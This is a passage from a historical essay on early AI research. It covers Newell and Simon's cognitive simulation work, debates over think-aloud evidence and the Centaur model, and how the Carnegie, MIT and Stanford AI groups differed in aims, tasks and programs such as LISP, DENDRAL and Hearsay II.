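This economy made EPAM forget much as people do. With the first syllable of each pair, the program stored only a partial cue to the second, just enough to find it in the net at that time. As the net grew, an old cue could lead to the wrong syllable. The right one was still in memory, and a little more practice could make it reachable again. Psychologists had long known that learning new material interferes with recalling old material, and that a person may get an answer right, then wrong, then right again. Feigenbaum wrote no rule for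 either effect, so their appearance was better evidence for the theory than if he had programmed them in.

### Production systems and *Human Problem Solving*

During the 1960s Newell and Simon began to write their theories as production systems, which are sets of IF-THEN rules that act when their conditions match the contents of memory. GPS had a fixed procedure for deciding what to do next, but in a production system the next step depends on which rules match, so researchers can add a rule without rewriting the whole program. Simon (1992) called productions "natural descendants" of the stimulus-response links of behaviorism, the school of psychology that explained behavior by its outward causes, though he said they were not identical. One difference is that a production can respond to a goal or idea in memory as well as to something outside the person.

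Newell tried the approach on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. A typical rule might be "IF a letter has just received a digit, THEN find a column with that letter and work it out." The right-hand column is D + D = T, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column adds L + L and the carried 1, so R must be odd. In the transcript, each of these conclusions is a new state of knowledge, and working out a column is the operation that produced it.

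*Human Problem Solving* (1972) brought this work together with studies of logic and chess. Newell and Simon analyzed a few people one at a time, in great detail. For the puzzle, they focused on one student, Subject 3, drew his search as a graph of several hundred states and moves, and counted how often their rules produced the move he had made. The rules accounted for most but not all of his moves. Newell and Simon had derived the rules from his own transcript, so a fairly close fit was to be expected. A stricter test would have been to predict his moves on a new puzzle before he tried it.

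Coding was another weak point, because a coder who knew the theory might read it into an ambiguous remark. Waterman and Newell tried to automate coding with a program called PAS-I, which turned what a subject had said into a description of the subject's changing knowledge. They treated this as an artificial intelligence problem in its own right, since the program had to interpret loose, unfinished speech.

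Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, accepted means-ends analysis as a general description of human thought but found that the 1972 framework did not account for how people vary in solving a problem or improve with practice. Anderson's own theory, ACT*, kept the production rules and gave each one a strength.

Newell's last large project, Soar, dealt with practice differently. He developed it in the 1980s with his former students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. When Soar's rules do not settle what to do next, the program sets a subgoal of resolving the impasse, then stores the solution as a new rule so that the same impasse does not stop it again. *GPS* (2002), a University at Buffalo course page, lists Soar as a descendant of GPS. In 1990 Newell proposed Soar as a candidate for a single theory of the whole mind.

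### Can people report how they think?

The method depends on what people say about their own thoughts, and in 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave strong reasons to doubt such reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice.

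Nisbett and Wilson also cited an older experiment on problem solving, which was closer to Newell and Simon's work. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Many found the solution soon after the experimenter brushed against a cord and set it swinging, but most of them did not mention this hint when they explained how they got the idea.

Anders Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that the kind of question matters. A shopper who has to explain a choice afterward may never have had the cause in mind and so may make up a plausible one. Someone who talks while solving a problem only has to say what is in short-term memory. On this account, talking aloud may slow people down but should not change what they do, whereas asking them to explain themselves might change it.

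Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) later pooled 94 comparisons of people thinking aloud and working in silence. They found that talking made practically no difference to accuracy, though asking for explanations did change performance. Even if talking does not affect accuracy, a report can be incomplete. Ericsson and Simon accepted that a step may leave nothing to report if it happens by quick recognition, as the idea of swinging the cord may have come. GPS also allowed for unconscious steps, so a gap in the transcript could not count against it. A transcript could refute the program only if it contained something the program did not do, as the engineering student's did.

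### Can a few puzzle-solvers stand for everyone?

Newell and Simon had a reasonable defense of their small samples. Averaging a hundred people who use different methods can produce a curve that describes none of them, and one transcript holds hundreds of separate steps to check. This argument supports a detailed theory of one person, but it doesn't show that other people, or other kinds of thinking, work the same way.

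The choice of tasks is the bigger problem. A logic exercise gives the starting point, the goal and the permitted moves, but much of the difficulty in ordinary problems lies in working those out. Simon and Newell conceded in 1961 that their tests covered a fairly limited range of formal problems, and tried to go further by considering how a child learns to speak. A child cannot compare the muscle movements for "dog" with the sound of the word, but can compare the sound it makes with the sound it heard, then correct the vowel or the first consonant separately. Searching among a few hundred speech sounds is far easier than searching among tens of thousands of whole words. The argument is ingenious, and the process resembles GPS's method of removing differences one at a time. But they had no program that learned to speak and no record of a child to compare it with, so the argument shows only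 that GPS might extend to learning speech.

### Does a matching trace show the same mechanism?

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus discussed the moment when the student at the blackboard went back to correct himself, which he thought refuted the theory. Newell and Simon regarded it as a gap to fill in a later version. Dreyfus compared it to the planetary movements that Ptolemy's astronomy never fully explained, and concluded that the student was doing something other than searching.

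One departure can't support that strong a conclusion, since a programmer could give GPS a way to recognize when it was about to undo its own work. Dreyfus had a stronger case when he questioned the habit of repairing the program. If researchers may add a rule after every mismatch, they can eventually match any transcript, and the match is then little evidence about the mind. To count as evidence, the added rule also has to predict something in the next person's transcript.

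The same question arises on a much larger scale with Centaur, a recent model described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025). Binz and colleagues made Centaur by further training a large language model on the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. It predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in all but one of the experiments. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step toward a unified theory of cognition.

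Centaur's critics accept that the collection of experiments is valuable, but in the title of their reply they call Centaur *A model without a theory*. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A model can therefore predict people's choices without having the limits that shape human decision-making.

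GPS would also fail a test of whether it remembered as people do, because it kept a record of its goals and of what it had tried, while a student at a blackboard soon loses track. But Newell and Simon compared it with people step by step, including the dead ends, and a sequence of steps is harder to match by accident than a final choice. They could also identify which part of the program produced each step, which helped them find what to change when it went wrong.

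Centaur does not show its workings in this way, but it can help improve a model that does. Binz and colleagues took an experiment in which people chose between options with good and bad ratings, and had another language model describe a strategy that would explain the choices. They turned the description into a simple formal model and looked for cases that Centaur predicted correctly and the simple model did not. In some of these, people had picked the option with fewer good ratings overall. After they revised the simple model, it predicted as well as Centaur, and a reader could still follow how it reached each choice.

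## How Carnegie differed from MIT and Stanford

MIT and Stanford had the other two leading AI groups of the 1960s. The mathematicians John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, and Marvin Minsky started the MIT group, and McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1962. Seymour Papert, who had worked in Geneva with the child psychologist Jean Piaget, soon joined Minsky at MIT. ARPA largely funded all three groups, and all three wrote programs that worked on symbols, but they disagreed about what such programs were for. By the late 1960s they compared roughly as follows.

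| | Carnegie | MIT | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Explain how people solve problems | Find principles of intelligence that hold for people and machines | Give machines common sense, sight and hands |
| Evidence of success | The program's steps match a person's | The program does something that seemed to need understanding | The conclusion follows from the facts, or the robot finishes the job |
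| Favored representation | Lists and tables of differences, later IF-THEN rules | Symbolic descriptions and procedures | Sentences of formal logic |
| Typical tasks | Logic exercises, letter arithmetic, chess | Analogy tests, toy blocks, children's stories | Everyday planning, seeing and stacking objects |
| Machines | Computers bought for the whole campus | PDP-6 and PDP-10 | PDP-6 and PDP-10 |
| Organization | A computer science department and a psychology department | An AI laboratory | An AI laboratory apart from the computer science department |

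### Where people drew the line at the time

In 1963 Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, another former Carnegie student, published *Computers and Thought*, the first well-known anthology of AI research. They divided most of it into two parts. "Artificial intelligence" covered programs that did something people would call intelligent, by any method, and "simulation of cognitive processes" covered programs meant to explain how people think.

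Feigenbaum and Feldman divided Carnegie's own programs, putting the Logic Theorist and a chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon under artificial intelligence, and GPS and EPAM under simulation. The division makes sense if it depends on the evidence that each program solved problems as people do. Newell and Simon had compared GPS with a student line by line, but they had not done this for the Logic Theorist.

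Minsky described three approaches in his introduction to *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), a collection of mostly MIT research. Some researchers looked for simple systems that would organize themselves, some built models of human behavior based on particular psychological theories, and some tried to build intelligent machines without caring whether the methods were humanlike. Carnegie's simulations belonged to the second approach, and most of the work in Minsky's collection belonged to the third.

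Even so, the Computer History Museum lists a paper from Ross Quillian's 1966 Carnegie Tech dissertation among the contents of Minsky's *Semantic Information Processing*. Quillian stored the meanings of words as a network of linked concepts. To compare two words, his program followed the links outward from each until the paths met. Quillian meant this as a theory of human memory, so his paper was a good example of the approach that Minsky had set apart from his own.

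In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) used the labels "cognitive simulation" and "semantic information processing" for successive periods, the first from 1957 to 1962 and the second from 1962 to 1967. These dates are misleading for Carnegie, where Newell and Simon kept developing their method through the 1960s and published their main book on it in 1972.

In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, Newell said that he and Simon always had "the psychology uppermost", while McCarthy's outlook was mathematical and technological. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on networks of artificial nerve cells. Newell thought nobody would choose those as a practical technology, so Minsky must have wanted to understand the mind. The interviewer, Norberg, objected that Minsky had told him he wanted to reproduce intelligence and didn't care whether the machine worked the way a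 person does, and Newell conceded the point.

The two descriptions are compatible if Minsky was looking for principles that apply to any intelligent thing. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, a 1977 essay by Ira Goldstein and Papert, gives the field's main theoretical goal as understanding intelligent processes whatever their physical form.

Newell also qualified what he had said about Carnegie by noting that researchers at GSIA applied the same techniques to management problems, under the name "heuristic programming". Fred Tonge, for example, wrote a program to divide the work on an assembly line among its stations. A factory manager would judge the program by the plan it produced and had no reason to ask whether a person would have found the plan the same way.

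### A program that scored like a fifteen-year-old

Thomas Evans's program ANALOGY, written at MIT, solved a kind of picture problem common in intelligence tests. Figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of several numbered answers? Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, explained the method in four steps:

1. Describe figures A and C in symbols, for example "there is a square below a circle".
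2. Change the description of A until it fits B.
3. Describe that change.
4. Make the same change to the description of C, and look for the answer that fits the result much better than the others do.

If no answer stands out, the program starts again with different descriptions. Suppose a big circle moves down between A and B, but the big figure in C is a triangle. The rule "move the big circle down" can't be applied to C, but "move the big figure down" fits both the change from A to B and the triangle in C.

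ANALOGY did about as well on standard tests as fifteen-year-olds. Minsky and Papert called its method a "mini-theory" of how a child might solve the same problems but acknowledged that, strictly speaking, its success proved nothing about how human intelligence works. A program and a teenager can get the same score while missing different questions, or choose the same answer for different reasons. Testing the mini-theory in the Carnegie way would have required recording teenagers as they thought aloud and checking which descriptions they tried, in what order, and where they went wrong.

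Minsky and Papert had little faith in that sort of evidence. They thought people were bad at describing their own mental processes, and that even eloquent descriptions rarely agreed with each other or with what people did. They judged a theory of vision by whether someone could use it to build a machine that sees.

But they did have theories of human thought, and they looked for evidence in what children said and drew. When they asked a five-year-old to draw a cube, he drew five faces, one in the middle touching the other four. He explained that he had left out the sixth because "you can't see the other one". They then showed him the usual slanted drawing, and he said it was no good because cubes aren't slanted.

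Minsky and Papert argued that the boy's version was in many ways the more accurate. Every face was square, and the middle face met four others, as the face of a real cube does. They concluded that children remember an object as a set of features and relations, and draw something that fits that description. The difficulty of drawing slanted lines can't fully explain the boy's version, because he also rejected a slanted cube that an adult had drawn for him. Still, a few children's drawings are much weaker evidence than a step-by-step comparison, and they support the general idea of symbolic descriptions more than the particular steps in ANALOGY.

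The MIT group had also moved away from Carnegie's usual tasks. Minsky and Papert wrote that toy blocks and children's stories suited their research better than the puzzles, games and theorem proving of AI's early years. Stories are hard because they leave out what everyone knows. A child who hears that Jack shook his piggy bank before a birthday party understands that he wants money for a present, although the story mentions neither.

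### McCarthy's logic and Stanford's robots

McCarthy had worked out his approach to common sense before he left MIT. In "Programs with Common Sense", a 1958 paper that Minsky reprinted ten years later, he proposed a program called the advice taker. People would give it facts written in formal logic, and it would draw conclusions from them.

In McCarthy's example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program starts with sentences that give his location, such as at(I, desk) and at(desk, home), and others stating that his car is at home and that his home and the airport are in the same county. It also has two rules, that a person can walk between places at home and can drive between places in the county. From these it should deduce that he can walk to the car and drive to the airport.

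In the Logic Theorist, logical formulas were the problems to be solved, and the program's knowledge of how to solve them was in procedures that Newell, Shaw and Simon had written. McCarthy instead wanted a machine to hold its knowledge of the world in logic, so that anyone could improve it by telling it something new, without rewriting the program. His proposal did not depend on whether people reason in logic.

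The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who heard McCarthy's paper in 1958, objected that the conclusion didn't follow, because a taxi might be cheaper or the man might decide to cancel his flight. Simon's satisficing chooser could have ignored the taxi and taken the first acceptable plan. McCarthy had a harder task because he wanted the right action to follow from what the program knew, which could require a great many facts.

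In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a further difficulty, which they called the frame problem. Driving to the airport changes where the car is but not its color. A person takes this for granted, but a program that relies on logic can derive that the color is the same only if it has been given a sentence that implies it. Writing such a sentence for every action and everything it does not change would be endless.

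Stanford's laboratory also connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms. Newell believed that the Stanford and MIT laboratories started their vision and robotics work themselves in the mid-1960s, without any push from ARPA. In 1971 a Stanford group described a robot system that solved Instant Insanity, a puzzle in which the player stacks four cubes so that each side of the stack shows four different colors. The system used a camera to locate the cubes and identify their colors, worked out the arrangement, and built the stack with the arm. Newell and Simon might have used the same puzzle to study how a person searches through the arrangements. For the Stanford group, the search was easier than getting a machine to see and handle the cubes.

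### Machines and laboratories

MIT and Stanford used the same computers, the PDP-6 and later the PDP-10, so they could easily exchange programs. Carnegie had to choose a machine for the whole university, and in 1965 it bought an IBM System/360. Newell thought this difference in machines did a good deal to separate Carnegie from the other two. He thought their interests separated them too, because people at MIT and Stanford cared about time-sharing and had no interest in psychology, management science or Perlis's work on programming.

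Personal ties mattered as well. McCarthy and Licklider had both worked at MIT, and Newell described Stanford's laboratory as an extension of MIT's. He described Carnegie as "out here in the provinces" and guessed that Licklider's office talked to MIT a hundred times as much as to Carnegie.

The AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford developed a culture of their own. For five or six years anyone could use the MIT machine without a password, and strangers around the country used it to read a draft paper of Minsky's. Carnegie had no laboratory where such a culture could develop, but Newell preferred its shared budget to the arrangement at Stanford, which he called an organizational disaster. Stanford's AI laboratory was rich, but as far as he could see it passed none of its money to the computer science department. Newell was comparing a rival with his own department and may have been biased, but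 he had heard about the shortage from the head of Stanford's department, George Forsythe, who often told him how hard it was to get anything from the university.

### What LISP and expert systems took from Carnegie

LISP, McCarthy's best-known programming language, took its basic data structure, the list, from work at Carnegie and RAND. McCarthy later wrote that he began to want a list-processing language for AI in the summer of 1956, at a Dartmouth College workshop where he learned about Newell, Shaw and Simon's IPL. Newell remembered a conversation during a summer visit to IBM in which McCarthy talked about the need for new languages. Newell already had a list-based language for chess at the time.

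McCarthy kept IPL's lists in LISP but changed almost everything else. IPL programmers wrote small steps one after another, much as in machine code, and had to track which memory cells were free. LISP let programmers write mathematical functions that could call themselves, and the system recovered unused cells automatically. LISP soon replaced IPL in most AI research.

Feigenbaum took Carnegie's ideas to Stanford. His early work was strict cognitive simulation. In the preface to his 1959 thesis, he credited both Newell and Simon with the original idea for EPAM. In a note in Stanford University's *Direct links to the Edward A. Feigenbaum*, he says that, as far as he knows, he never mentioned Newell's part anywhere else. After moving to Stanford in 1965, he worked with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others on DENDRAL, one of the first expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists'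 knowledge to problems in their field.

DENDRAL was designed to work out the structure of a molecule from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart and weighs the pieces. The program generated structures that fitted the chemical formula, used chemists' rules to discard unlikely ones, predicted the pieces each remaining structure would produce, and compared the predictions with the measurements. This is a heuristic search, and Feigenbaum's group got many of the heuristics by asking chemists how they worked. But the program's purpose was to find the right molecule, whether or not it made the same false starts as a chemist. Stanford University's list of Feigenbaum's publications shows how much his work changed, from the 1961 manual for IPL-V, written with Newell and others, to a 1980 book on DENDRAL.

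### Reddy and the speech program

Raj Reddy moved from Stanford to Carnegie in 1969. He brought graduate students and SAIL, the Stanford laboratory's programming language, and they kept in touch with the laboratory over ARPA's new computer network. Newell thought Carnegie had needed someone from that environment to change its habits. He also credited Gordon Bell, a computer designer who had arrived a year earlier, with helping to change them. Bell and his colleagues built C.mmp, a large computer made of many small ones, without asking ARPA first. Larry Roberts, who then ran the agency's computing office, was furious when he found out.

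Reddy worked on speech recognition. Research on it had nearly stopped after John Pierce of Bell Labs published a letter arguing that it was hardly worth doing. At an ARPA meeting, several researchers persuaded Roberts to revive it, and Roberts asked Newell to lead a committee to judge whether the idea was sound. The committee's report became the plan for a five-year program with about fifteen specific targets, including ones for vocabulary size and system speed. Newell later chaired the steering committee, which "killed our friends," as he put it, by dropping some of the competing projects halfway through the program.

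At the end the committee visited each group and tested its system. By Newell's account, two systems met the targets, Carnegie's Hearsay II and Harpy. Some of the losing groups disputed the result bitterly. Newell counted as an independent member of the committee although he worked in the same department as Reddy, which he admitted was "a little inconsistency". But the program had set its targets five years earlier and in unusual detail, so the judges had less room to favor anyone.

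Hearsay II had separate parts that handled sounds, words and grammar. They wrote their guesses in a shared area of memory, called a blackboard, where each part could build on or correct the others'. Harpy instead combined the same kinds of knowledge in advance into one large network of the sound sequences it could recognize, then searched the network, keeping only the most promising paths.

Both systems had to pass an engineering test but did not have to reproduce the mistakes of human listeners. In that respect the project was closer to work at MIT and Stanford than to *Human Problem Solving*. Newell was still thinking about psychology, however, and later wrote a paper on how Harpy might be rebuilt as a production system and serve as a theory of how people perceive speech.

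### More power or more knowledge?

In lectures published in 1974, Minsky and Papert distinguished two strategies for making machines more intelligent. One is to increase the machine's general power, for example with a faster computer, a better search method or a stronger system of deduction, which should help with every problem equally. The other is to give it more knowledge, along with better ways to organize that knowledge and recognize when it applies. They favored the second strategy. They thought a very clever person might have much the same general methods as anyone else, but know more about particular things and how to use that knowledge.

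GPS needed knowledge about each task, in the form of a table of rules and differences, and could do nothing without it. It otherwise seems to fit the first strategy, since it used one method for every task, and its short list of solved problems supports Minsky and Papert's criticism.

Newell and Simon also had a reason to study general methods. They gave logic exercises to students who had never studied logic, so the students had little special knowledge and had to rely on methods they could use anywhere. A theory of how beginners think should therefore emphasize those methods. Simon's later research showed that experts think differently. In 1973 he and William Chase found that a chess master could look at a position from a real game for a few seconds and reproduce it far better than a beginner could, but had almost no such advantage when the pieces were placed at random. They estimated that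 a master recognizes tens of thousands of patterns.

The distinction between power and knowledge fits Carnegie's later programs poorly. Each rule in a production system can hold a separate piece of knowledge, and Hearsay II depended on combining several kinds of knowledge. Stanford is also hard to classify. McCarthy followed the knowledge strategy in wanting to give machines a great many facts, but he relied on general deduction to use them, and Minsky and Papert distrusted that sort of power. DENDRAL is the clearest example of the knowledge strategy they recommended, but its designer had learned to program from Newell and Simon.
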